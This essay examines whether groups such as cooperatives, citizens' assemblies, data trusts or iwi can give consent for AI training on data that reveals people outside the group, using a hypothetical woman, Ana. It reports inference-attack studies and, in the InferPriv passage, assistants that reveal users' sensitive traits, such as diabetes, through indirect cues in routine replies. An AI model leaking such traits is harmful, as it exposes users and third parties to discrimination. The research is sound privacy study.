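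All of those attacks require access to a working model. Song and Palanisamy (2026) needed no such access in *Taipan*. They trained a model on one network in which people's sensitive attributes were visible, then applied it to different people whose sensitive attributes had been removed. The attacker still sees the targets' ties and other attributes, but learns how these relate to the sensitive ones only from people in the first network.

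They measured success partly by AUC, which is the chance that the model ranks a random person who has a trait above a random person who doesn't. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. They also counted how often the model got every one of a person's sensitive attributes right. The ranges below cover three versions of the attack, and Pokec is a social network:

| Training data and targets | Average AUC | All attributes right | All right when guessing from base rates |
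|---|---|---|---|
| Separate parts of the same Pokec dataset | 71–80% | 47–57% | 18–22% |
| Pokec users from different provinces | 64–66% | 32–35% | 19% |
| Two unrelated credit datasets | 51–54% | 33–44% | 35% |

The attack's results in the last of these tests are close to chance, although Song and Palanisamy describe it as still effective there. The table does support the conclusion that patterns carry over between similar populations and weaken as the populations diverge. Users in one province could therefore help expose users in another, even if no ties connect them.

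Withholding data did little to stop the attack. With only 10% of the sensitive labels in the training network, the attack remained competitive with simpler models that had all of them. If 90% of a population refused to disclose a trait, the remaining tenth might supply enough examples to guess it for everyone else. People with many ties and people whose neighbours resembled them were most at risk.

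### When the person wrote nothing

The 86.7% and 84.6% figures can't be carried over to Ana, because the language models used posts that the targets had written themselves, and Taipan's targets had profiles with only the sensitive parts missing. Her friends' posts probably contain fewer clues about her than her own would have, although a friend who writes about her often could make up much of the difference.

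Few studies infer someone's traits from what other people wrote, and most of them predate current language models. The survey *Inference Attacks* (2024) describes two. Alipour and colleagues inferred users' gender from the comments under pictures they had posted, and Pijani and colleagues did so from the emoticons that commenters left. The 2017 Twitter study by Jurgens, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky also inferred traits from other people's writing. But the targets in all three studies had accounts, and in the two comment studies they had published the posts their friends were responding to. Gender is also one of the easier traits to infer from how friends address someone.

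No one seems to have published a direct test, in which a current language model is given only what an absent person's friends have written and that person then checks whether its guesses are right.

The closest recent evidence comes from *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), which used a language model to draw inferences from data on participants' phones, including guesses about diagnoses and medication. About 70% of the inferences concerned the phone's owner. Another 23.9% fell into the category "User or Someone Close To Them", and 2.3% contained the name of a user, friend or relative.

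The 23.9% is hard to interpret because the category, as worded, includes inferences that might be about the phone's owner. Participants also judged accuracy themselves, and an owner may not know whether a guess about a friend's health is correct. Still, the study shows that a model analyzing one person's phone data will produce guesses about the people around them, even though nobody asked those people for permission.

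### Assistants that handle other people's information

AI assistants now routinely read private data such as mailboxes, calendars and shared documents, nearly all of which describe people other than the user. Permission usually comes from the user alone. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) gives the example that a user may authorise an assistant to read a shared calendar without authorising it to infer another participant's emotional state. The paper suggests that assistants keep a record of who else appears in such data and what authority each person has over it.

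Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that ended up involving other people. They identified 118 risks and classified the additional people by how they became involved. Of the 123 classifications, 100 were for people who dealt with an assistant directly, for example by sharing an account or receiving a message from the assistant. Fifteen were mainly for people whom an assistant's microphone or camera picked up. Only 8 were for people like Ana, whose information was in someone else's messages or files.

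The review counts what researchers have written about, so those 8 cases show how little they have studied the problem, not that it is rare. One of the studies, by Minje Kim and Keeheon Lee, is about agents that combine details from a user's messages, emails and calendar to infer sensitive facts about people the user knows. Chen and colleagues found that 53 of the 58 studies dated from 2025 or 2026, so the evidence may improve quickly.

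An assistant could in principle protect Ana by noticing that a file concerns her and holding back. Hussain and colleagues tested whether models notice. They used a language model to write 97 short scenarios in which someone considers sharing data that involves several people, such as a group photo, a contact list or meeting notes. They then questioned eight open models about them, six from the Qwen2.5 family and two from Llama 3.1.

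Six of the eight models recognised more than 90% of the time that the data belonged to more than one person. The models were worse at naming the other people it affected. The best did so about 80% of the time, and the other seven at most about 74%. This is a serious weakness, because an assistant that can't identify who is affected can't ask for their permission.

When the researchers asked whether sharing would be appropriate, the two largest Qwen models answered correctly 91% to 96% of the time, while five of the eight models scored below about 77%. But a model that always answered "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second would have scored 100% on both, because in every scenario the data belonged to several people and sharing it was wrong. The models date from 2024, and the test covered only their answers about sharing. Hussain and colleagues cite earlier work that found a model's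 answers to privacy questions don't reliably predict what it does when carrying out a task.

An assistant can give away a secret without ever stating it. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models the stored memories of invented users, including records that pointed to a sensitive trait such as diabetes, pregnancy or debt. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, travel and meals. Another language model, playing the recipient, read each reply and made three guesses about the user's sensitive traits.

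The researchers counted only tasks that an assistant could complete without acting on the trait, and they subtracted how often the recipient guessed the trait correctly when the memories contained no sensitive records. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the trait in fewer than 1% of cases, but the recipient could still guess it in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% respectively. For example, a request for a room with a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast points to diabetes without naming it. The two other models did worse on both measures.

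These rates overstate the risk of a single message, since a case counted as a leak if any of five sampled replies revealed the trait. Huang and colleagues tested only the users' own secrets, but an assistant that books dinner for its user and Ana could reveal Ana's condition in the same way, by asking the restaurant for something only she needs.

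## Can a group give permission for its members or for outsiders?

Suppose Ana's ten friends form a cooperative and vote seven to three to let a developer train a model on their posts. Dora votes in favour, and Emil votes against but stays a member. Ana never joined, though some of the posts mention her and others contain clues about her. The effect of the cooperative's permission on Emil and Ana depends on what the cooperative can waive, whether Ana has any claim against being the target of an inference, and how a group could acquire authority over someone else's claim.

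### Organised and algorithmic groups

The cooperative is an organised group because its members know they belong to it and it can make decisions. It can hold meetings, elect someone to sign contracts, and keep its promises even after some members leave. An algorithmic group is a set of people whom a computation classes together, usually without their knowledge, such as everyone in a database who rents alone and buys a certain painkiller. A developer can't get consent from such a group because it has nobody to speak for it.

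Much of the early debate about such groups appears in *Group Privacy*, a collection edited by Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017). In it, Bart van der Sloot, a legal scholar, points out that it is often unclear who belongs to such a group and who could say what it wants. The membership changes whenever an analyst changes the criteria, and one person may belong to more than a thousand such groups at any moment. The members may also disagree. Taylor and colleagues imagine a news site that adapts its content for "male conservative sports fans". One reader likes the result, another doesn't care, a third objects because the label is wrong, and a fourth objects even though it is right. Members of a fan club could debate the question and vote on it, but readers who share only a profile can't.

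The philosopher Luciano Floridi nevertheless defends a right to privacy for groups that algorithms create. One objection is that such groups are arbitrary. Ana and her ten friends alone can be sorted into 2,048 different subsets, counting the empty one, and it seems absurd that each should have rights. Floridi replies that groups are designed, rather than discovered or invented. Someone starts with a purpose and picks out people by the features that matter for it. A retailer that wants to advertise to pregnant women in Oxford makes them a group by looking for them. We can therefore ask whether the retailer has wronged a group without first listing every possible group in Oxford. On Floridi's view, the women can have a group right to privacy even if they never learn of the profiling.

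Floridi uses a pile of books to explain how a group's rights relate to its members' rights. If every book is flammable, so is the pile, but the pile can be too heavy to lift even though no single book is. Some group rights come from the members' individual rights, as the pile's flammability comes from the books. For example, a California law lets minors delete things they have posted online, and minors have that right as a group only because each minor has it. Other rights belong to the group as a whole, like the pile's weight. When relatives hold a private funeral, it would be odd to say that each mourner has a separate right to one, rather than that they have the right together.

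The funeral is a convincing example of a right that belongs to a group, but the mourners are, briefly, an organised group. They know one another, decide whom to invite, and could agree to let a reporter in. The women on the retailer's list can do none of this. Floridi's better argument for protecting them is that data users usually want the whole category and care little about anyone in it. "Most of us are sardines," he writes, and a net is meant for the shoal. That is a good reason to protect such a group, but it doesn't give the group a way to consent.

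"Group privacy" covers two different things, one of which is a group's own secrets. A union planning a strike has a claim that the employer not read its plans, and it can waive that claim by briefing a journalist. This fits both main theories of what rights are for. One holds that rights protect the holder's interests, and the union has an interest in secrecy that outlasts any particular worker's membership. The other holds that rights give the holder control over other people's duties, and the union has officers who can exercise that control.

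The second aim is protection from inferences about anyone who shares some feature. People who buy the same painkiller may all want insurers not to guess their illnesses, but that shared interest is only the sum of their separate ones, and nobody can exercise control for them all. Philosophers who draw this distinction conclude that a right against inference, if there is one, belongs to individuals. The buyers could organise and make decisions, but only for those who took part.

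Some defenders of group privacy would still give algorithmic groups a right of their own. They start from Floridi's view that information about a group is part of what the group is, so tampering with it is closer to kidnapping than to trespass. They add that no single member owns a profile. If one borrower defaults, a lender may raise its risk estimate for everyone who fits the same profile, including people it has not yet dealt with. A group, like an infant, may also be owed something without having to act, and someone else could act on the interests it would presumably have if it were aware of itself. The strongest form of the right would let the group's representatives control how companies profile it, while a weaker form would only let them oversee the profiling.

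It is hard to accept that a shopping category has an identity that others can violate, since the category has no view of itself to distort. Even if it does have such an identity, that does little to support group consent. Infants can be wronged but can't waive their rights, so if algorithmic groups are like infants, they need guardians to give permission for them, and that permission needs its own justification.

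Haleh Asgarinia defends this protection without relying on a group right. In *Limiting Access to Certain Anonymous Information*, Asgarinia (2024) imagines researchers who cluster the anonymous records of some 60,000 shoppers and find that 88% of the people with a certain buying pattern are gay. A hostile government then denies jobs and schooling to everyone who shops that way, discriminating against a group without identifying anyone in the data.

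Asgarinia considers two ways the group might hold a right against this. Its members could hold the right jointly only if they had interests as members, and people who don't know they are in a group have no such interests. The group could hold the right as a single body only if it remained the same group while people came and went, as a football club does, but a cluster is just whoever is in it. Asgarinia therefore bases the protection on the political theorist Robert Goodin's principle that people have special obligations to those who are particularly vulnerable to their actions. On this principle, data analysts have a duty to restrict access to dangerous patterns, for example by encrypting the model that contains them.

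A hypothetical case by Nathaniel Raymond, a former aid worker who contributed to *Group Privacy*, shows why such a duty might be needed. A UN agency publishes a map of the refugee camps with the most arrivals and carefully leaves out a centre for former child soldiers. Another agency writes on its blog that it is helping former child soldiers at the camp with the most arrivals, which it does not name. An armed group combines the map and the blog post, attacks the camp and abducts the children. Neither agency published personal data or had any reason to ask for an individual's consent, yet only the agencies could have seen the danger in time.

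One weakness of Asgarinia's proposal is that it asks analysts to judge who is vulnerable, when their employers often pay them to find these patterns. Asgarinia also denies that the duty conflicts with public health, arguing that discrimination defeats the aims of public health. That seems too quick, because the same pattern can help a clinic find patients and help an insurer avoid them. The paper expressly sets aside inferences from friends' data, so applying the duty to Ana is an extension, but a natural one, because the duty depends on how exposed a person is and not on how she came to be exposed. A vote by her friends couldn't cancel the duty, since it wouldn't make Ana any less vulnerable.

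### Does an inference wrong the person it is about?

If guessing Ana's illness from her friends' posts wrongs nobody, the developer needs no permission to do it, and there is no consent for a group to give in her place. The case of the identical twins Peter and Carl tests whether such a guess wrongs anyone. In Munch and Mainz's full version, Carl took the same genetic test years before Peter and told no one, because he thought the result was not his alone to share. When Peter posts that he is predisposed to heart disease, Carl calls him, furious. Peter answers that he has a right to share facts about himself.

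Carl can argue that a claim to keep his medical facts private would be worth little if it stopped people from reading his file but let them deduce what is in it, since the same people would end up knowing the same thing. Peter also knew that they were twins, so he can't say the consequence surprised him. Ana could similarly argue that if an employer turns her down because of her epilepsy, it hardly matters to her whether he found a document or inferred the condition from eleven posts about hospital visits and a cancelled driving test.

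Peter replies that Carl is asking for a veto over what Peter may say about his own heart. Peter might need to talk about it to get support or raise money for treatment. A general rule of this kind would be much worse, because a man could not write about the years he spent caring for his sister, and a woman could not describe leaving a violent husband, unless the other person agreed. Taylor and colleagues mention a long-standing feminist worry that privacy for the family as a unit has helped men hide abuse. A veto for everyone who appears in someone else's story would carry the same risk.

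This freedom covers a friend's own life and the inferences that follow from it. It doesn't obviously cover a post that says "Ana has epilepsy", because that discloses something about Ana. Many posts fall in between, such as one about a night the writer spent in a hospital waiting for news of a friend.

Munch and Mainz base their defence of people like Peter on what people can know, rather than on the value of free speech. A duty is fair, they say, only if the facts that determine it are in principle accessible to the person who has it. In one of their examples, Miles is worried about his brother, who has been behaving strangely, and talks to a friend about it without mentioning anything medical. But the friend has read a lot of medical papers and works out what is wrong with the brother. If people had a duty not to enable inferences about others, Miles would have breached it, although he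 had no way to tell. If he had stayed silent to be safe, he might have given up a friend's advice needlessly.

Munch and Mainz add an argument from fairness. If people had to answer for whatever others could infer from their words, then it seems that a person who shares something about himself should also count as permitting every inference from it. Someone who sends a friend a holiday photograph would have agreed to let the friend infer from a missing wedding ring that his marriage was in trouble. That is clearly too harsh on the sender. But if he keeps his claim against such inferences while everyone else must guard against enabling them, other people bear all the risk of a mistake. They conclude that the only fair arrangement is one in which sharing facts about oneself neither violates other people's privacy nor waives one's own claims against inference, if such claims exist.

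Their argument makes an exception for the twins, because it is common knowledge that identical twins have the same genes. Peter could foresee exactly what he was revealing. Munch and Mainz think such cases are rare, and for now they may be right, but the exception depends on what people know, which changes over time. Most people who post online are probably now aware, at least vaguely, that companies train models on what they write. Few could say what a particular post reveals about a particular friend, so the argument still applies to them, though perhaps less strongly than it would have ten years ago. Munch and Mainz accept that a person who knowingly supplies data to a privacy-invading system may do wrong, but they class this as contributing to someone else's wrongdoing, not as a breach of the friend's privacy.

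None of this excuses the people who draw the inferences. A company that builds a system to guess diagnoses knows what it is trying to find, whereas Miles can't know what his friend will work out. Munch and Mainz apply the same test to the owners of anonymised databases, who have a duty to reduce the risk of re-identification because they can learn about it. They also suggest that those who routinely exploit these dependencies may have duties too, and that citizens may owe one another regulation that limits the damage.

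There is a reasonable case that even the person who draws the inference does nothing wrong. People infer things about each other all the time and often can't help it. Anyone who sees a colleague clear her desk will guess that she has lost her job. A strict right against inference would also stop a great deal of research. Under such a right, smokers could have blocked the research showing that smoking causes cancer, and the people who later quit because of it would have been worse off.

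These examples rule out an absolute right against inference but leave room for a limited one, such as a right to as much protection as others can give without undue burden. On that view, a neighbour who can't help noticing Ana's symptoms does nothing wrong, whereas an employer who collects her friends' posts to find out whether she is ill probably does. A developer who trains a general-purpose model is harder to judge, because someone else usually asks the model about Ana later. If anyone wrongs her by inference, it is chiefly that person, but a developer who could easily have made the model refuse such requests shares the responsibility.

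Suppose some inferences do wrong Ana. None of her friends can waive her claim alone, so the cooperative could waive it by vote only if it has some authority over her that no individual friend has.

### Where could a group's authority come from?

There are at least four places to look, and they give different results for the three people in the example:

| Source of authority | Dora, who voted yes | Emil, who was outvoted | Ana, who never joined |
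|---|---|---|---|
| The person's own authorisation | Covers her, within the terms she accepted | Covers him if he agreed in advance to accept such votes | Does not cover her |
| Membership with a real exit | Covers her | Covers him only if he could leave in time, with his data | She has nothing to leave |
| A democratic procedure among everyone affected | Can bind her fairly | Can bind him fairly without his consent | Can bind her fairly without her consent, if it includes her |
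| A trustee's duty | Lets the trustee act for her | Requires the trustee to consider his interests too | Can justify refusing for her more easily than permitting |

Authorisation is the simplest of these and the only one that keeps the full force of consent. If Emil joined under rules that let a majority license members' posts, he agreed to the procedure and can't reject a result merely because he dislikes it. John Locke argued similarly that people who form a political society agree to be bound by its majority. But Emil's agreement covers only what the rules described. If he joined a cooperative that licensed posts to local newspapers, a vote to license them for training a model that profiles people's health goes beyond what he agreed to.

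If the rules don't cover the matter and Emil only voted, he may still have consented. Ward argues in *Consent and Voting* that voting sometimes amounts to consent, depending on what people take a vote to mean. Emil has a practical reason to vote, since he might defeat the proposal, but by voting he may appear to accept the outcome. On Ward's account, he can avoid appearing to accept it only if he can signal to the others what his vote means. A cooperative could make this easy by letting members vote while reserving their own data, but it would then have to remove Emil's posts from the licence if he lost.

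Ana hasn't authorised anyone. Philosophers disagree about whether consent requires only a mental attitude or also an outward act, and *Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) lists this as an open question. Ana hasn't consented on either view, because she has neither formed the attitude nor done anything to express it.

An argument from membership goes further by treating staying in a group as a form of agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* recounts Socrates' argument that by living in Athens for so long he had entered into an agreement with its laws. Staying is some evidence of agreement when a member can readily leave a cooperative and take his posts with him without losing anything, but much weaker evidence when leaving would deprive him of his income or all his contacts. Timing also matters for training data, because if a member leaves after training, most of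 the influence of his posts remains in the model.

Ana can't opt out by leaving the group because she was never a member. Her friendships expose her, and she could escape only by ending them. Even then, her friends would remember her and might write about her. If friendship is a kind of membership that creates obligations, as some philosophers say of families and nations, the obligation it most plausibly creates is to be discreet about one's friends. It would be strange if being Ana's friend gave someone the authority to license facts about her.

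A procedure that includes everyone affected, including Ana, avoids this problem. She might have a vote or an equal chance of a seat on a panel. Even if she loses, she has had the same say as everyone else, rather than having her friends decide for her. But it is hard to know who should take part, since the patterns that expose her come from strangers and will expose other strangers. Even a perfect procedure would give Ana only a share in the decision, so she still could not decide for herself.

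Trustees have another kind of authority. They act for people who can't easily act for themselves, and must serve those people's interests rather than their own preferences. A trustee could act for everyone a dataset mentions. This would help Ana in one way, because the trustee could object to a dangerous use long before she heard of it. But she is a competent adult whom nobody has consulted, so it is hard to see how a trustee could waive her claims.

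A body might have enough authority to refuse on behalf of outsiders without having enough to give permission for them. If a trustee refuses on Ana's behalf, she keeps her claim and can still give her own permission later. But a trustee who gives permission purports to remove her claim, and she can't easily get it back after training. Still, a trustee who always refused would be doing the job badly, because refusals restrict what Ana's friends can do with their own writing and may deprive patients of a useful model.

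### Consent and legitimate government

People live under many rules they never agreed to. Emil should obey the speed limit even if he voted against every politician who supported it, and so should a tourist who cannot vote. *Political Obligations of Obedience and of Participation* notes that everyone subject to the law has a duty to obey it, not only the citizens who make it. If group consent worked like legislation, Ana's lack of consent might not matter.

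Philosophers have offered several explanations of how a law can bind people who haven't agreed to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* divides them into three families. Transactional theories base the duty to obey on something that passed between citizen and state, either consent or a benefit that calls for gratitude or a fair return. Natural duty theories base it on duties everyone already has, such as supporting institutions that protect people's rights. Associative theories base it on membership. Simmons (2019) notes in *Obligation, political* that some sceptics reject all of these explanations and think most citizens, even of decent states, have no duty to obey the law as such.

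Under all of these theories, the cooperative has a weak claim to authority over Ana. It has given her nothing for which she owes a return, it doesn't protect her rights, and she isn't a member. A public body would have a stronger claim. If a legislature set up a panel, limited what it could approve and let people appeal to a court, the panel's decisions might well bind Ana as a speed limit does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes political authority from mere political power. A company that can copy everyone's posts has power over Ana, but it doesn't gain authority over her by holding a vote of its own users.

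A legitimate decision still isn't Ana's consent. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that some appeals to consent are really attempts to show that an arrangement is acceptable, whatever people have agreed to.

The difference affects what people are owed. If a landowner gives her field to a railway, the railway owes her nothing more. If the state lawfully takes the field, it owes her compensation and an explanation, because it has overridden a claim she never gave up. A panel that approves a training corpus without the consent of the people in it would likewise owe them reasons, a way to complain, and perhaps a share of the proceeds. It would owe them none of this if its vote had really been their consent.

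A person's consent can also permit things that a government may not impose. Ana can allow a researcher to publish her diagnosis, but a majority that voted to publish it would wrong her, however carefully it deliberated. Taylor and colleagues similarly worry about authorities that assess risks only for whole populations and then claim to have respected everyone's rights. They want group privacy to add protection for the individual right, not replace it.

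Defenders of group consent can reasonably reply that individual consent isn't self-government either. When Ana's friends click "agree" one at a time, they decide what others can learn about her, without a meeting or any duty to consider her. Requiring Ana's own consent for everything would reverse the problem, since her refusal would bind ten other people. Kyi and colleagues similarly argue that privacy is partly a collective good, because people who can't or won't protect their own data reveal things about others. They also cite an experiment in which participants with different privacy preferences tried to negotiate a shared setting and reached agreement in 97.5% of the scenarios, in a little over three minutes on average. Only the negotiators' preferences counted, so the result is weak evidence about cases like Ana's, but it does suggest that collective decisions about privacy aren't hopeless.

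This reply shows that some decisions about data have to be made collectively, but not that the result is consent. A defender could grant that. People speak of "the consent of the governed" and of a parliament's consent to a tax without supposing that each taxpayer has agreed. If "group consent" means only this, the phrase is harmless, as long as nobody treats the claims of people like Ana as waived.

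A deeper defence would question whether Ana's claim exists independently of what her community decides. Munch and Mainz mention the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that convention settles how far the right to privacy extends. Societies have different customs about salaries, nudity and photographs of strangers, and none of them seems to be the only correct one. If convention sets the boundary, a fair collective decision could move it. The group can't waive Ana's claim against a certain use of data by consenting, but it could set a rule under which she no longer has that claim.

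The argument probably works for part of privacy. It needs a rule that applies to everyone, including the people who vote for it, so a deal between one cooperative and one developer wouldn't qualify. Convention also can't settle everything, or a majority could abolish a minority's privacy by changing its customs. Munch and Mainz note that another philosopher, Andrei Marmor, doubts that privacy depends on convention alone. A public decision to let developers learn from ordinary street photographs might change what Ana can reasonably expect when she goes out, but a decision to let them work out which of her neighbours have epilepsy would more likely deprive those neighbours of something they were owed.

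## What forms could group consent take?

A vote among Ana's ten friends is one way to reach a joint decision about training data. Researchers have also proposed randomly selected assemblies, data unions and data trusts. Some Indigenous communities already set terms for the use of their languages and records. Website operators decide what crawlers may copy, and in practice they often decide for the people their pages describe.

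| Scheme | Who decides | By what rule | Whom it covers | How a person leaves | A model already trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent assembly (a proposal) | Randomly selected residents | At least 75% agreement | Everyone in the jurisdiction | Individual opt-out | The proposal doesn't say |
| Data union or cooperative | Members, or officers they elect | Usually a majority vote | Members | Resigns and withdraws data | Depends on the contract |
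| Data trust | A trustee | Duty to serve the beneficiaries | People whose data the trust holds | Depends on the trust's terms | Depends on the contract |
| Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster | The broadcaster and its partners, after talks with tribes | Negotiated agreement | Contributors, and anyone who uses its tools | Contributors keep ownership of their material | The broadcaster controls its use |
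| Robots.txt and terms of service | The website operator | The operator's own choice | Everything on the site | Asks the operator | No effect |
| Publishers' collective licence | A committee of publishers | Standard contract | Participating publishers' content | No route for people in the articles | Depends on the contract |

Distributed consent is a setting that shares a person's data only with contacts who keep an agreed level of privacy. It isn't in the table because it coordinates individual choices without a joint decision.

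### Consent assemblies

The most detailed proposal is the consent assembly of Kyi and colleagues. They adapt it from citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected residents study a public question and make recommendations. Ireland has used these to consider same-sex marriage and abortion.

A regulator or company first submits a written request describing the proposed data use, the reasons for it and its likely effects. A neutral body, such as the national data protection authority, then invites a random sample of the population. Citizens' assemblies typically send 10,000 to 30,000 invitations. A lottery then selects 30 to 200 of those who accept, in proportions that match the population on traits such as age and gender. Kyi and colleagues would also balance the panel by attitudes to privacy. This may be hard to do well, because organisers would first have to survey people about those attitudes,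 and those who dislike giving out information are probably the least likely to answer.

Members then hear from and question the company, lawyers, independent experts and campaign groups, which can take weeks on a difficult topic. They deliberate partly in small groups, usually with a neutral facilitator, and ideally they can also negotiate terms with the company. Kyi and colleagues want assemblies to decide on purposes, such as measuring whether adverts work, because a separate assembly for every company would be unmanageable.

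An assembly can accept the use, reject it, or accept it on conditions, such as limits on which companies may collect the data or how long they may keep it. Kyi and colleagues suggest that organisers pass on only recommendations with at least 75% support, a threshold that citizens' assemblies often use. The threshold would apply to refusals as well as approvals, so on a panel of 100, a yes-or-no vote with 26 to 74 members in favour would produce no recommendation.

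The proposal sets no default for when there is no recommendation. If the default is no training, 26 members who object can block a use that the other 74 want. If developers can carry on as before, 26 members who approve of scraping can keep it going even if the other 74 object.

Such splits may be uncommon. Kyi and colleagues cite a study of citizens' assemblies in which 90% of proposed policies had more than 70% agreement. A consent assembly could also add conditions until most members were satisfied, but a company's request probably leaves less room for compromise than an open policy question.

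Kyi and colleagues would convene a new assembly, with new members, whenever the technology or the law changes, rather than set a fixed expiry date for decisions. AI changes so fast that following this rule strictly would keep assemblies almost permanently in session, so someone would have to decide which changes require a new one.

A company could also revise its proposal after a refusal and ask again. This favours approval in the long run, because a refusal can be reversed but training is very hard to undo. If each new assembly had an independent 20% chance of approving, the chance of at least one approval in five attempts would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A long compulsory wait between requests would reduce the problem.

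### An imagined refusal

Kyi and colleagues illustrate their proposal with two invented stories. In one, an assembly lets websites collect usage data to improve the sites, but not to run experiments on visitors or design addictive features.

In the other story, a start-up training an image model offers several platforms money for pictures their users have uploaded. The platforms would share pictures only from users who had once agreed to a purpose such as "sharing data with third parties". But many of the pictures show people who aren't tagged or have no account, and the platforms can't trace them all, so they ask for an assembly. The data protection authority includes both people who have uploaded photos to the platforms and people who haven't. It runs a separate assembly of women and racialised people because of the harm AI systems have done to these groups.

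After hearing from the start-up, the platforms and independent experts, the assembly refuses. Its members argue that users agreed to share their data before they could have known about image generators, so the original permission doesn't cover this use.

The assembly is fictional. The paper uses speculative design, a method in which researchers imagine a future system in detail to work out what it would require. An outside expert on citizens' assemblies checked that the stories were realistic, but the researchers wrote the ending themselves, so the refusal is not evidence of how real people would vote.

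The members' reasoning has a weakness, though, because they refuse on the basis of what the uploaders didn't know. Kyi and colleagues suggest that the companies could ask a new assembly about pictures uploaded since people became aware of generative AI. Those uploaders would know more about what they were permitting, but the guests in their wedding photographs would have permitted no more than before. Including non-users in the assembly lets people like Ana speak, but it helps them only if the assembly treats their position as a separate question.

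Kyi and colleagues would apply a subgroup's decision to the wider population it represents. If the general assembly had approved the deal but the separate assembly for women and racialised people had refused it, the start-up would have had to remove pictures of people in those groups. To find them, it would probably have used software to guess the gender and race of everyone in the collection, and many of those who refused might have wanted to prevent that kind of inference.

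### Drawbacks and the limits of opting out

Kyi and colleagues admit that their scheme gives individuals less privacy and autonomy than asking each person would. They also concede that it fits badly with the European requirement that consent be specific, because an assembly may not reflect each person's preferences about each organisation. They suggest that assemblies could instead set defaults, which individuals would then accept or change. This would fit the requirement better, but individuals would still give the final permission, so the assembly would support individual consent rather than replace it.

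Another drawback is the time required. A large citizens' assembly has about 100 members who deliberate for about 20 days, so one decision takes about 2,000 person-days, not counting the time of staff and experts. Kyi and colleagues suggest meeting online, perhaps with an AI moderator. If organisers use one, they should probably avoid one built by a company that wants the data.

Companies might also try to manipulate an assembly. Kyi and colleagues want a neutral organiser, and they cite research suggesting that members can see through attempts to frame an issue in a company's favour. With AI training, however, the company may be the only party that knows exactly how it will use the data, in which case independent experts couldn't check or correct its claims.

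Kyi and colleagues recommend an individual opt-out to protect people who disagree with a decision. This works reasonably well for someone like Emil, who has an account. When he asks to leave, the platform finds and withholds everything under his username.

Ana has no account, so the platform has nothing of hers to withhold from training. It could look for her in other people's pictures, but she would first have to supply a photograph of herself for comparison, which would give more data to a company she wanted to avoid. A search for her name or face would still miss a friend's post about "a friend who had to cancel her driving test again". Even if the platform removed every such item, her friends' posts about their own lives would remain. Her opt-out would therefore not change the earlier calculation about her religion, which used only her friends' memberships.

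Extending the opt-out to everything that might reveal something about Ana would require deleting much of what ten other people had chosen to share. That would give her the veto over their speech that Munch and Mainz reject.

### Data unions, cooperatives and trusts

A membership body decides only for people who joined it, so its authority over them is easier to explain than an assembly's. Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes two kinds in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. Members of a data cooperative own it together, as customers own a credit union, so they control how it manages and analyses their data. In a data trust, a trustee controls pooled data and must act in the interests of the data subjects. A third kind, the data union, bargains with companies on its members' behalf, much as a trade union does.

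The trustee's duty could help Ana, depending on whom it covers. If Emil puts a post about her into a trust, both of them are data subjects. A trustee who owed a duty to both would have to consider Ana's interests, even if she had never heard of the trust, and would need a way to find out what they were. If the duty covers only people who contribute data, it excludes her, as the cooperative does.

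Garrido-Merchán draws on Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. She found that lasting institutions tend to have clear boundaries and to let most people affected by their rules help change them. A fishery can often meet both conditions, because the people its rules affect are mostly the people who fish there. A data cooperative has more trouble meeting both. If only Ana's ten friends can join, Ana is affected but has no say. Letting in everyone affected would leave the cooperative without a clear boundary, since the friends' data affects strangers too.

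*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) proposes "dynamic data unions", which would form around the needs of a particular machine-learning task and recruit people who belong to no existing collective. For example, a developer that needed recordings of a rare speech disorder might have to deal with a union of the people who could supply them. This could turn an algorithmic group into an organised one. But the union would recruit people for the data they could contribute, so it would leave out Ana, who contributes none.

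Any such body also needs a way to enforce a refusal. If the friends' posts are on public pages, a crawler can copy them however the cooperative votes. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) therefore proposes joint ventures that would pool data, negotiate licences and block the ways developers can train on data without negotiating. It also recommends that American regulators confirm that such ventures don't break antitrust law, which generally bars competitors from fixing terms together.

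It is hard to find well-documented cases from 2025 or 2026 of a union, cooperative or trust of ordinary people licensing or refusing AI training. The literature covers some working bodies, such as the health-data cooperative MIDATA, but much of it consists of proposed designs. The clearest examples of collective terms for AI come from Indigenous organisations and publishers.

### Māori data governance

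Te Hiku Media is a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs collectively to five iwi, or tribes. It builds speech-recognition tools for te reo Māori, the Māori language. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025), it trains its models only on material contributed with full consent. Its archive holds around 1,000 hours of speech, and contributors keep ownership of their data.

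Te Hiku's licence takes its name from kaitiakitanga, or guardianship, and prohibits the use of its tools for discrimination, surveillance or tracking. The ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, notes that the licence covers all of Te Hiku's partnerships with outside agencies. Kukutai (2024) reports that the licence for the tools' API also prohibits building collections of Māori-language data.

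*Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024), a release from the public broadcaster RNZ, describes how one set of terms came about. RNZ and Te Hiku signed an agreement in December 2023 on access to old radio recordings. Ngā Taonga, the archive that holds them, then consulted iwi at a meeting and in direct conversations. The three organisations agreed on four conditions:

- nobody may make money from access to the recordings;
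- the material must already have been broadcast and carry no restrictions;
- nobody may rebroadcast or reuse it except as agreed;
- a review must check how well the tools handle dialects and transcribe names that are no longer in use.

The first batch came from a collection already open to the public. RNZ had never before opened its archive for developing AI tools.

Some of the people on the older recordings have presumably died, so nobody could ask them. Talking to their iwi was a sensible alternative, and more convincing than a vote by Ana's friends would be, because iwi are organised groups with a long-standing interest in the language and the developer belongs to them. The ban on surveillance may also protect people who are only mentioned in a recording, since it limits what anyone may do with the tools, whoever the target is.

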